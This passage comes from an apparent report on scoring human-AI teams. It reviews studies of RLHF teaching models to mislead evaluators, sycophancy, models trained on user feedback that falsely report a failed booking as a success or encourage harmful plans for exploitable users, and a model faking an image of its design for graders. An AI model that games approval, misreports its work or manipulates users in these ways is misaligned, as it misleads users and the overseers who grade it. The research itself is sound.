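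The same measure can't detect the effect of the coin flips. Two equally skilled analysts could receive agents with opposite leanings, reach opposite recommendations from the same data, and both get full marks. The result depended mostly on the coin flip and only a little on the analyst's reasons. By the swap test, replacing the analyst with a program that accepted whatever the agent favored would have left 86 percent of the analytical decisions unchanged.

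Discernment doesn't help here either. Herdagdelen and colleagues point out that research on overreliance normally assumes a right answer, which determines when a person should have refused the AI's advice. When both options are defensible, no acceptance counts as a mistake, and α and β have no meaning. In practice, as *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) points out, an analysis can look sound while depending on judgment calls that its author barely considered. A scoring rule that also rewards speed would make this worse, because an agent can save time by arguing early for one option instead of discussing the other.

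The agent in the trial was told which sides to take, but ordinary agents favor some options even without such instructions. When the researchers ran the agent without assigned sides, it picked the same five options in 91 percent of runs. If analysts followed these default choices as often as they followed the randomly assigned sides (86 percent of the time), any two of them would agree on a given decision about 76 percent of the time (0.86² + 0.14²), even if they had no views in common. That figure is probably too high, because analysts might follow an agent less when it isn't trying to convince them. Herdagdelen and colleagues nevertheless warn that many teams using one model could produce a false consensus, with apparently independent analysts confirming each other's results.

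Nobody trained this agent to win acceptance. A one-paragraph instruction to argue honestly for a side was enough to settle most of the decisions, so a developer optimizing for acceptance would not need to teach the AI to lie.

### What models learn from approval

The evidence on training comes from an older experiment, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). It tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a model better at its task or only makes it seem better. The experiment used two small language models. One read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve coding problems. Both tasks have answer keys, so Wen and colleagues could compare what people approved with what was correct.

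The researchers trained two versions of the reading model, each with a different reward model, a program that predicts human judgments. One reward model had learned from people's evaluations of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two AI models. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. Their evaluators checked programs with a few simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem.

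Thirty-five experienced readers and ten student programmers judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. The readers had three minutes per question, and the programmers had ten minutes per program.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, evaluations of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
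| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. In the first row, evaluators after training did worse than if they had tossed a coin between the two answers.

By a rough estimate, nearly all the extra approvals went to wrong outputs. An extra approval of a wrong output adds an error, and an extra approval of a correct output removes one. If correctness stayed exactly the same, evaluators approved about 11, 8 and 14 more wrong outputs out of every 100 outputs in the three setups. Their approvals of correct outputs fell by about 5 in the first, rose by 1 in the second and hardly changed in the third. This is worse than blanket persuasion, which also gets people to accept more correct answers. In the acceptance model's terms, training raised β and did little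 or nothing to raise α.

The evaluators were still checking. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. So this failure differs from rubber-stamping, and paying people to read more carefully might not have prevented it.

After training, the outputs were harder to check. The reading model still invented evidence, but more plausibly, and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, with subtler fallacies. Programs were less readable, so evaluators relied more on running tests. Wrong programs from the trained model could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first. One program from the trained model passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27 percent of the tests in the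 answer key. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58 percent and was easier to recognize as wrong.

The models that Wen and colleagues trained on correctness got more answers right and misled people far less often when they were wrong. So a team score checked against a good answer key should produce much less of this behavior than one based on approval, though it could still reward persuasion where the AI is above the threshold.

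The experiment is limited by its small, now old models and by the little time its evaluators had. The programming result came from only 10 programmers and just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). The programming reward also contained no human feedback, so one could object that the model merely learned to pass easy tests. Wen and colleagues reply that their reward correlated with evaluators' judgments (0.59) almost as strongly as those judgments correlated with each other (0.63), and more strongly than true correctness did (0.49). The reward therefore imitates these evaluators fairly well, though perhaps not programmers who check more thoroughly.

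Developers might not notice such a change in their own models. A method that had detected deliberately sabotaged programs almost perfectly did little better than chance on the programs from this training. Developers who check a few examples by eye could be misled in the same way as the evaluators.

### Explanations as evidence and as persuasion

An explanation can help a person find a mistake, or it can just make the answer more convincing. Either effect raises the team score when the AI is good enough, so researchers who measure only the score can't tell which one occurred. Vaccaro and colleagues found higher augmentation with explanations, which could mean that the explanations informed people, or only that they led people to accept more answers from an AI that was better at the task than they were.

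*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that longer explanations made users more confident in an answer even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy. Users were better at judging which answers to trust when the wording of the explanation reflected the model's own confidence. A developer therefore has an incentive to lengthen explanations if they reward acceptance, and to have the system express doubt where there is doubt if they reward users' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

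Training an AI to persuade can also make it less truthful. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested language models in political conversations with almost 77,000 people. Training models for persuasion increased their effect on people's opinions by up to 51 percent, and changing their instructions increased it by up to 27 percent. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Political opinions have no answer key, so the study's setup did not penalize false claims that persuaded people. A team score based on correct answers would penalize a false claim that led the user to accept a wrong answer, but not one that helped persuade the user to accept a correct answer.

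Checking an AI's claims elsewhere may not protect people from accepting wrong ones. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that an AI was right most of the time but not always, then let them research its answers online. The participants became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. People who already expect the AI to be right may search for support and stop when they find it.

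In another experiment, with 192 people and questions on which the AI was right 75 percent of the time, Recchia and colleagues had some participants first read the AI's arguments for both possible answers. This helped people when the AI was wrong but gave no overall advantage, presumably because it also made them doubt correct answers. We would expect this trade-off from the threshold, since making people more skeptical of everything is the opposite of persuading them to accept everything. A developer optimizing for the average score would have no reason to keep the procedure. Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest something similar for agents that advise on judgment calls. When a judgment call has no right answer, hearing both sides can't make people doubt a correct one, so the only drawback might be the extra time.

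Synergy is a better test of whether explanations inform people, because accepting every AI recommendation can never raise it above zero. In the re-analysis by Berger and colleagues, explanations were associated with positive synergy only when participants also got feedback on their decisions. People may need to see an AI's explanations succeed and fail before they can tell good ones from bad ones.

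The positive half of that finding, for explanations with feedback, is uncertain. It comes from 24 effect sizes, and its range of plausible values (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. The negative half, for explanations without feedback, comes from 148 effect sizes and is clearly below zero (−0.48 to −0.11). Without explanations, feedback seemed to make no difference to synergy. Outside the laboratory, feedback is often late or missing. A doctor who accepts a well-argued wrong diagnosis may not learn of the mistake for months, if at all, and by then she will probably have forgotten which argument convinced her.

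## Systems tuned for user satisfaction

A hospital may need months to find out whether a diagnosis was right, but it can ask the doctor how she liked working with the AI as soon as she closes the file. Satisfaction is an attractive part of a team score because it is easy to collect, even for tasks that have no answer key. It is also part of good collaboration, since people tend to abandon even an accurate assistant if they dislike it. Kulveit and colleagues list satisfaction among their thirteen metrics and propose measuring it with standard usability questionnaires and combining it with objective results.

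A score that combines accuracy with user satisfaction can rise while accuracy falls. Suppose a hospital scores each team by averaging the percentage of correct diagnoses and the doctors' satisfaction on a 100-point scale. A team with 78 percent correct diagnoses and a satisfaction rating of 70 scores 74. The developer then makes the AI agree more readily with whatever the doctor already suspects. Correct diagnoses fall to 74 percent, satisfaction rises to 80, and the score rises to 77.

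### How a mild preference becomes a strong habit

The AI in this example has become more *sycophantic*. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines sycophancy as a tendency to affirm what a user says or implies even when it conflicts with the facts or sound judgment. The paper also gives a mathematical account of how training on people's preferences can increase sycophancy.

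In the usual method, a reward model learns from people's votes between pairs of replies. It gives each reply a score r, so that the difference between two scores predicts the votes:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

In an idealized version of the training that follows, the new probability of a reply is proportional to

old probability × e^(ηr),

where η is how hard the training pushes toward reward.

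Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model can either agree with it or correct it. If 60 percent of voters prefer the reply that agrees, that reply's score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training then multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5^η. The table shows the result for a model that agreed 20 percent of the time before training.

| Training pressure (η) | Replies that agree with the false belief |
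|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 94% |

The voters' mild preference stays the same, but the model ends up agreeing almost every time. The change is much smaller if the model was initially nearly sure of its answer. A model that initially agreed only 1 percent of the time would agree 7 percent of the time at η = 5.

Real models can give many different replies. Light training increases sycophancy if the agreeing replies score higher on average. Heavy training can increase it even if most agreeing replies score poorly, as long as a few score exceptionally high, so a developer who compares only the averages could miss the problem. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often favored agreement, and that behavior drifted in every setup they tried. They also derived the smallest penalty on agreement that keeps training from making a model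 more sycophantic.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

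OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with different weights. A 2025 update to GPT-4o added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier chats and added fresher data. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made the shift toward sycophancy worse. In its first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback."

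OpenAI released the sycophantic version after its standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' response over the testers' impressions, which it later called the wrong decision. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to hold back a release over behavior problems even when user tests look good.

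The user test was a weak check because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs ratings as the training, so a model that had learned to win thumbs-up would probably pass. The cause of the sycophancy is less certain. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't report any experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

### Training on hearts

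In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies from the Meta AI chatbot would get a heart reaction from users. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart. The researchers then used the reward model to train a large language model.

They made three versions that differed only in the weight on hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The weights on helpfulness and safety were 0.7 and 0.3. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users. Compared with the version that ignored hearts, the one with a weight of 0.1 got 9.7 percent more hearts and the one with 0.3 got 28 percent more. Both did worse on the helpfulness and safety rewards, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight.

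The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. When Han and colleagues optimized too strongly for heart reactions, the model began to add closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so a warm goodbye is a sign that the conversation went well. This is a causal Goodhart failure, because adding the goodbye doesn't make the conversation better. The reward model also tended to give lower scores to appropriate refusals, which users seldom reward.

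### What training can find when some users are easy to exploit

An earlier experiment shows how much further this can go with no other reward to limit it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained small language models on ratings from users simulated by other language models. The main model had already had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all the situations they tried.

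In one experiment, an assistant tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see this and tended to give a bad rating if the assistant mentioned an error. The assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the trip was a good idea. In another experiment, simulated users told a chatbot acting as a therapist that they wanted to take drugs, steal or hurt someone, and it learned to encourage them because they rewarded it for being supportive.

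Most real people would presumably not reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only 2 percent of users rewarding it. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and encouraged their plans, while it gave everyone else suitable advice. This chatbot did not differ from the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and an average satisfaction score would presumably not have revealed the problem either.

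The countermeasures only partly worked. Mixing in safety training did little in the therapy setting, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. Using another AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the booking assistant from falsely claiming success, but the assistant then learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to notice.

Because Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward harm, the experiment doesn't measure how many real people would reward it. Real products also combine several rewards, as Meta's did, and the changes Han and colleagues reported were much milder. The booking result needs the weakest assumption, which is that people who can't see that a booking failed might give a good rating when told it succeeded.

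### Flattering advice and the people who ask for it

Real people also give higher ratings to advice that takes their side. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 leading AI models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were wrong in a dispute. The forum had judged all these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them 51 percent of the time on average.

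Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute that the forum had judged against them, and read a reply that supported or criticized them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table compares those who had the supportive chatbot with those who had the critical one.

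| Outcome in the live chats | Difference with the supportive chatbot |
|---|---|
| Belief that they had been in the right | +25% |
| Willingness to apologize or repair the relationship | −10% |
| Rated quality of the replies | +9% |
| Trust in the chatbot's ability | +8% |
| Trust in its morals | +9% |
| Stated likelihood of using it again | +13% |

One of the imagined-dispute experiments also varied whether participants thought the reply came from a person or an AI. They trusted the AI less and rated its reply lower, but the reply influenced them just as much. So a low satisfaction score doesn't mean the advice had no effect.

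The comparison probably exaggerates people's taste for flattery. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, the critical chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable," whatever had happened. Some participants may simply have disliked being condemned, and there was no neutral chatbot for comparison. Nobody knew who was at fault in the live conflicts, so the supportive chatbot may sometimes have been right. The imagined disputes produced the same pattern without this problem, because other people had judged them. The evidence for "dependence" is weaker because it relies on what people said about future use after a single reply or chat.

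A developer who chose between these two chatbots by user ratings would still pick the one that left people less willing to apologize. The other person in the dispute, who might have received the apology, doesn't rate the chatbots.

### Conversations in which people hand over their judgment

A sycophantic AI leaves the user's first opinion in place, so the result still reflects the user's view, although that view is untested. An AI can also please people by deciding for them what to think.

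Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for both patterns in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. The team used an AI classifier to find conversations with *disempowerment potential*, meaning a risk that users come away with false beliefs, adopt value judgments that aren't really theirs, or act against their own values. In some, Claude confirmed a user's belief that people were persecuting them. In others, it called a user's partner "toxic" or wrote romantic messages that the user seemed to send word for word. The most common severe risk, that of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

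Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-up than average, for all three kinds of risk. The pattern was similar across topics, so it doesn't seem to arise merely because people rate conversations about relationships more generously.

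The ratings differed when a conversation contained signs that the harm had already happened. The share of thumbs-up was still above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted against their values or taken on someone else's value judgments. Many users in the second group expressed regret, for instance about a message they had sent ("it wasn't me"). Ratings can therefore reflect harm that people recognize, but people who have come to believe something false usually don't know it.

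These findings are observational, and few users rate their conversations. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a reply that left the question to them. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some users may have wanted to hand over the decision and been right to do so.

The researchers also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. For each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, they generated 32 replies and selected those the reward model scored highest. The share of disempowering replies changed little. A reward with broader criteria thus seems safer than raw user ratings, but it didn't protect users on these prompts.

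### Liking a teammate and scoring well with it

The people in these examples were rating advice, which seldom has a clear score. Hanabi is a cooperative card game with a score, so researchers can use it to compare how much people like a teammate with how well they do together. Players try to lay cards in order, but they can't see their own hands and may give each other only a few kinds of hints.

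Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, had 241 people each play with two of eight AI bots. They played four games with each bot, the first as practice. Participants then rated the bot on teamwork, trust, predictability and mutual understanding, which Siu and colleagues combined into a teamwork rating. Participants earned an extra dollar for each point they averaged, which gave them a reason to care about the score.

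The table shows how strongly several measures correlated with the teamwork rating. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. One bot played at random and did very badly. Including it inflates many of the correlations, so the last column leaves it out.

| Measure | All bots | Without the random bot |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the human and the bot together | 0.35 | 0.20 |
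| Bot's score when playing with a copy of itself | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Bot's average score with other kinds of bots | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Variety of the bot's moves | −0.09 | 0.30 |
| How closely successive moves of the two players are linked | 0.52 | 0.33 |

The team's score accounts for about 12 percent of the variation in ratings (0.35²), or 4 percent without the random bot. Several measures taken without any human in the game predicted the ratings better. The comparison is a little unfair to the team score, because each person played only three scored games with a bot, and the resulting noise weakens the score's correlation with the ratings. The last measure in the table was also fitted with a more flexible curve than the others. Even the best measure leaves most of the variation unexplained.

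Obvious blunders seem to have mattered a good deal. Bots got much lower ratings if they more often discarded cards that their information showed were playable. Siu and colleagues suggest training bots to avoid moves that merely look like mistakes to a human partner, because such moves damage trust. That would probably raise satisfaction, but it could also rule out good moves that people don't understand. A bot trained on its partner's approval might never play a move like the one the Go program AlphaGo made against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which looked like an error but turned out to be decisive.

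### What satisfaction can tell a developer

Satisfaction still has some value as a measure. In Hanabi, higher scores went with somewhat better ratings. Han and colleagues found that replies likely to get hearts were generally more helpful, and that people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. OpenAI still regards a thumbs-down as a useful sign that something went wrong.

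Some things are also hard to learn without asking the user. An answer key can't show that an assistant saved a doctor an hour of searching, or that it made her explain the same thing four times. And a woman writing her father's eulogy can judge better than any outside grader whether the text says what she wanted.

CollabLLM, a training method that Wu, Galley and colleagues presented in 2025, suggests that developers can raise user satisfaction by helping people reach their goals. Language models usually learn to give the best next reply, which encourages them to guess what a vague request means. In CollabLLM, a simulated user continues the conversation for several turns during training. The assistant's reward depends on how the conversation turns out, including whether it achieves the user's goal and how much text it takes. An AI judge also rates how interactive the assistant is. A clarifying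 question can therefore earn a reward even though it doesn't answer the request.

In tests with simulated users, on tasks such as writing documents, CollabLLM performed an average of 18.5 percent better than the models it was compared with. In a study with 201 people, user satisfaction rose by 17.6 percent and people spent 10.4 percent less time. The satisfaction result is encouraging and could serve as a partly independent check, because the satisfaction of real users wasn't part of the training reward. The study didn't measure whether people learned anything or could have done the work alone afterwards. An assistant that asks good questions might also still make most of the decisions.

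The difference from the GPT-4o update suggests that developers should keep at least one measure of satisfaction out of training. If they train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, they need another way to judge the result, such as interviews or ratings collected weeks later. The delay would also give users time to regret sending a message or discover that a booking was never made. Later ratings wouldn't reveal false beliefs that users still hold, so factual claims need a separate check.

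User satisfaction deserves more weight when the user is the main person affected. A eulogy writer's satisfaction is close to the purpose of the work, while a doctor's is only a means to treating patients. Low ratings may also be more useful than high ones. A designer could subtract points when people find an assistant frustrating but add none when they are delighted. This would remove most of the reward for flattery while still penalizing an assistant that wastes people's time.

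Even then, averaging satisfaction with accuracy lets a developer trade one for the other. The hospital could avoid this by reporting the two separately and rejecting any update that lowers the number of correct diagnoses. The more agreeable AI would fail that test, since doctors using it were more satisfied but got four more diagnoses wrong in every hundred.

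## When the human teammate also grades the joint work

A hospital can reject AI updates that lower the number of correct diagnoses only if it can tell which diagnoses are correct. It can check old cases against the answers on file, but for new patients it may have nobody to ask except the doctor who worked on the case with the AI. *Circular scoring* means scoring joint work by the judgment of a person who helped produce it.

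When a doctor grades diagnoses she made with an AI, she will usually miss the same errors she missed while working, because she can't mark down a mistake she doesn't know about. This problem is different from tuning for satisfaction, since it can occur even if she finds the AI tiresome and grades as honestly as she can.

### How a missed error becomes a success

Suppose the AI is right on 90 of 100 cases and the doctor never rejects a correct answer. When she catches a wrong answer, she finds the right one 40 percent of the time (h_w = 0.4), and she knows when she has failed. When she grades the cases afterwards, she passes every diagnosis she believes to be correct.

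A doctor who approves the joint work without checking it passes all 100 results, although only 90 are right. A more careful doctor catches 5 of the 10 errors and repairs 2 of them. She fails the 3 results she couldn't repair and passes the other 97, including 5 with errors she never noticed.

| Errors the doctor catches | True team score | Score she records |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Half | 0.92 | 0.97 |
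| All | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The recorded order is the reverse of the true one. In the notation of the acceptance model, with α = 1,

recorded score = T + (1 − p)β,

so the record exceeds the truth by exactly the share of cases with an error she missed. Each further error she catches adds 0.4 of a correct case to the true total, on average, and takes 0.6 of a case off the recorded one.

With the careful doctor, a developer who optimized the recorded score would gain more from hiding the AI's errors than from halving them. Halving the errors raises the recorded score from 0.97 to 0.985. Making them impossible to notice raises it to 1.00, while the true score falls from 0.92 to 0.90. With the rubber-stamping doctor, no improvement in accuracy changes the recorded score.

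The reversal depends on the doctor knowing which repairs failed. If she is as sure of her wrong repairs as of her correct ones, both doctors record the same score, 1.00. New information, such as a late lab result, would let her catch some errors when grading and narrow the gap.

### Developers who thought they were faster

People can also misjudge how much the AI helped them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known measurement of this, which concerns speed. It comes from a randomized trial at METR, an organization that tests AI systems. Sixteen programmers supplied 246 real tasks from large projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI.

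Before the study, the programmers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and afterward they estimated that it had cut their time by 20 percent. They actually took 19 percent longer with AI. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, their estimate implies about 80 minutes with it, while the measured effect implies 119.

The programmers also reported the measured times, task by task and mostly with screen recordings running, so they could evidently keep track of time. They were also fairly good at forecasting which tasks would take longer, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. They misjudged how their times compared with how long the same work would have taken without AI, a comparison anyone must make to estimate how much AI helps them.

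The trial provides less evidence about quality. Other developers usually reviewed the code before it went into the project, and its quality looked similar with and without AI. People seem unlikely to judge unnoticed mistakes better than they judge time, but Becker and colleagues didn't test that.

The size of the slowdown is uncertain too, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. A reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, puts the probability of a slowdown at 66 to 79 percent and finds the data compatible with large effects in either direction. But even if AI had slowed these programmers by only 2 percent, their estimate would have been off by 22 percentage points.

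The result also comes from older AI tools. In February, METR (2026) reported on a second trial, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 percent less, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because many developers refused to take part or held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two hours with AI. METR measured the times itself, but which tasks it could measure depended on what the developers expected from AI.

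In a survey of 349 technical workers published in May, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported gain in the value of their work was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR had expected this difference because people use AI for tasks that would otherwise not be worth the time, such as building an interactive dashboard for a project that hardly needs one. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

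METR's own staff reported the smallest gains. They knew about the 2025 result, which may have made their estimates more accurate or just more cautious. METR recommends that companies survey managers or productivity researchers rather than the workers. This reduces the circularity, although a manager who sees only finished work may miss the same mistakes the workers do.

### Ratings that move while the work stays the same

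Developers who use ratings to track progress also need the ratings to mean the same thing from one month to the next. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, tested this with researchers at Duke University. Each researcher rated two sets of seven research ideas from 0 to 10, days or weeks apart. Six ideas in each set came from an AI. The seventh came from a recent paper in the researcher's field and was the same in both sets, which the participants didn't know in advance.

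Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned an AI evaluator to the first ratings and used it to pick the second round's AI ideas from a pool of 100 for each person. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones, which many researchers would report as an improvement, but the rating of the unchanged idea had risen by 0.44 points. After Zhang and colleagues subtracted the shift in each person's rating of the unchanged idea, the new ideas scored 0.16 points lower than the old ones (95 percent confidence interval −0.77 to 0.45).

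The upward drift is less certain than the paper's title suggests. An early version, with 57 researchers, reported a rise of 0.61 points, which chance would rarely produce (p = 0.005). The revised version, with 63 researchers, reported a rise of 0.44 points, which chance could plausibly explain (p = 0.121). The corrected comparison is also consistent with a real gain of almost half a point. The study shows how easily a change in the raters could be mistaken for a change in the AI when nobody includes an unchanged item, but it doesn't establish that raters grow more generous or that the tuning failed.

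The participants rated ideas they had not helped write. If a doctor grades her own joint work with an AI for months, her grades could drift further from the work's actual quality as she gets used to the AI's style, or she could become stricter as she sees the consequences of its mistakes.

### AI graders that learn the same mistakes

Because human grading is expensive, developers often train an AI grader to predict it. Suppose each rating is

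r = q + b + e,

where q is the true quality, b is an error that all the raters share and e is an error peculiar to one rating. Averaging many ratings shrinks e toward zero but doesn't change b, so an AI grader trained on a million ratings learns to predict q + b. If it copied the rubber-stamping doctor perfectly, it would pass every diagnosis, and its developer would see 100 percent agreement with human judgment.

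The experiment by Wen and colleagues fits this account, because their reading model learned to win evaluators' approval for wrong answers. Those evaluators were outside the team. Teammates' ratings would also carry over any errors they had missed during the work.

An AI grader can also go wrong on work unlike the work it was tuned on. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an AI judge for a benchmark that asks whether a client would accept an AI's work. The center set the judge's threshold to match the 3.3 percent acceptance rate human judges had given four earlier models, but the judge "badly overshot" on two newer ones. A team score graded by AI would be open to this failure to transfer as well as to inherited error, which is a separate problem.

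### Graders who had no part in the work

The obvious remedy is to have somebody else grade. Suppose an outside grader catches a share g of the wrong results and never fails a correct one. The recorded score is then

1 − g(1 − T).

With g = 0.5, the rubber-stamping team gets 0.95 and the careful team gets 0.96. Both scores are too high, but their order is correct, and it stays correct for any g above zero as long as g is the same for both teams. A mediocre outside grader can therefore rank the teams correctly even when an equally perceptive teammate gets the order wrong.

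However, g may differ between teams. In Wen and colleagues' study, g was lower for outside evaluators after training had made the outputs more convincing. An outsider trained at the same hospital may share the doctor's blind spots. Graders also have to check the work itself, not just its presentation. In the center's examples, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a good-looking picture of its design, and graders could see what it had built only by looking at the 3D model.

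Keeping graders from knowing how the work was made, or which AI was involved, stops their opinions of AI from affecting the grade. It can also hide context they need. A grader who doesn't know that a patient refused surgery may mark a sensible treatment plan as a mistake.

The main drawback of outside grading is the expert time it takes. Outsiders can reduce this by checking only a random sample of the cases the doctor passed. In the example, they would find that 90 percent of the rubber-stamping doctor's passes were correct, and about 95 percent of the careful doctor's (92 of 97). Multiplying each percentage by the share of cases that doctor passed gives the true scores, 0.90 and 0.92. But detecting small differences requires large samples. If the two teams handled different cases, an evaluator would need about 3,200 independently graded cases from each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting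 a difference between 90 and 92 percent.

Reviewers' time is already scarce in software. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools. Programmers produced more with AI agents, but reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision, so only part of the gain reached the firms' output. A company that wanted independent grades for its human-AI teams would probably be asking the same overworked reviewers for them.

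### Outcomes that nobody has to judge

Some results can be measured without a grader. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight working hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning an AI model. METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. METR measured the program's running time, so nobody had to estimate how much the AI had helped.

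*Cyborg evals*, which proposes more tests of this kind, suggests other tasks with checkable results, including copying existing software that comes with good tests, playing games and forecasting events. It recommends comparing people who use the current AI with people who use the next one, because developers willing to work without AI are becoming hard to find. That comparison measures progress between models, but it can't measure augmentation or synergy without solo scores.

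A large developer can afford such tests. *we need to get serious about uplift studies* estimates that 50 one-hour tasks would cost about $10,000 per new model, and perhaps ten times as much with experts in a valuable field. The more serious problem is that easily checked results cover only part of what people want. According to METR's *Notas de investigación*, the Spanish edition of its research notes, project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests.

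An objective count can also mislead. In the 2025 trial, programmers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, but they wrote 47 percent more lines of code per hour of forecast work, so a score based on lines of code would have shown a large gain.

### Waiting for the result, or hiding the argument

A hospital could instead grade a diagnosis six months later, after further tests and the course of the illness have confirmed or overturned it. This new evidence may reveal an error the doctor missed both when diagnosing and when grading. But by then the developer may have replaced the model, and some patients will have gone elsewhere or recovered despite a wrong diagnosis. In other fields, waiting for the outcome is impractical. Zhang and colleagues used ratings because carrying out every research idea would have taken too much time and money.

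Delaying the grading helps much less if the grader gets no new evidence. A doctor who rereads the same file a month later may apply different standards and still miss the same problems. Zhang and colleagues advise evaluators to repeat some unchanged items in every round and report how consistently people rate them. A hospital could do this by mixing a few old cases into each month's grading, though that would duplicate some work.

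Evaluators can also have people grade a result before they see the AI's reasoning, so that a persuasive argument can't affect the grade. The teammate can't grade this way because she read the reasoning while she worked. She could instead write down her own diagnosis before consulting the AI, and an outsider could check every case where the final answer differs from hers.

Suppose the doctor, working alone, gets 80 percent of the cases right where the AI is right and 40 percent where it is wrong. If the team then adopts all of the AI's answers, her notes will differ from 18 of the AI's 90 correct answers and from 4 to 10 of its 10 wrong ones, depending on how often she makes the same mistake as the AI. The outsider therefore checks 22 to 28 cases instead of 100. But the doctor has to work through every case herself, which uses up much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

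Judging first did not help the physicians in the heart-sound trial, where the purpose was to improve their decisions. Here the early judgment only marks cases for someone else to check, so it can be useful even if the doctor then accepts the AI's answer. Hiding the reasoning from outside graders can make errors harder to catch, since a false step or an invented source is sometimes the easiest sign that a conclusion is wrong.

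### When the user's aims are the standard

None of these remedies fully works for the woman writing her father's eulogy, because she is the best judge of whether it says what she wanted. An independent panel would avoid having her grade her own work, but it would score the eulogy against other people's aims.

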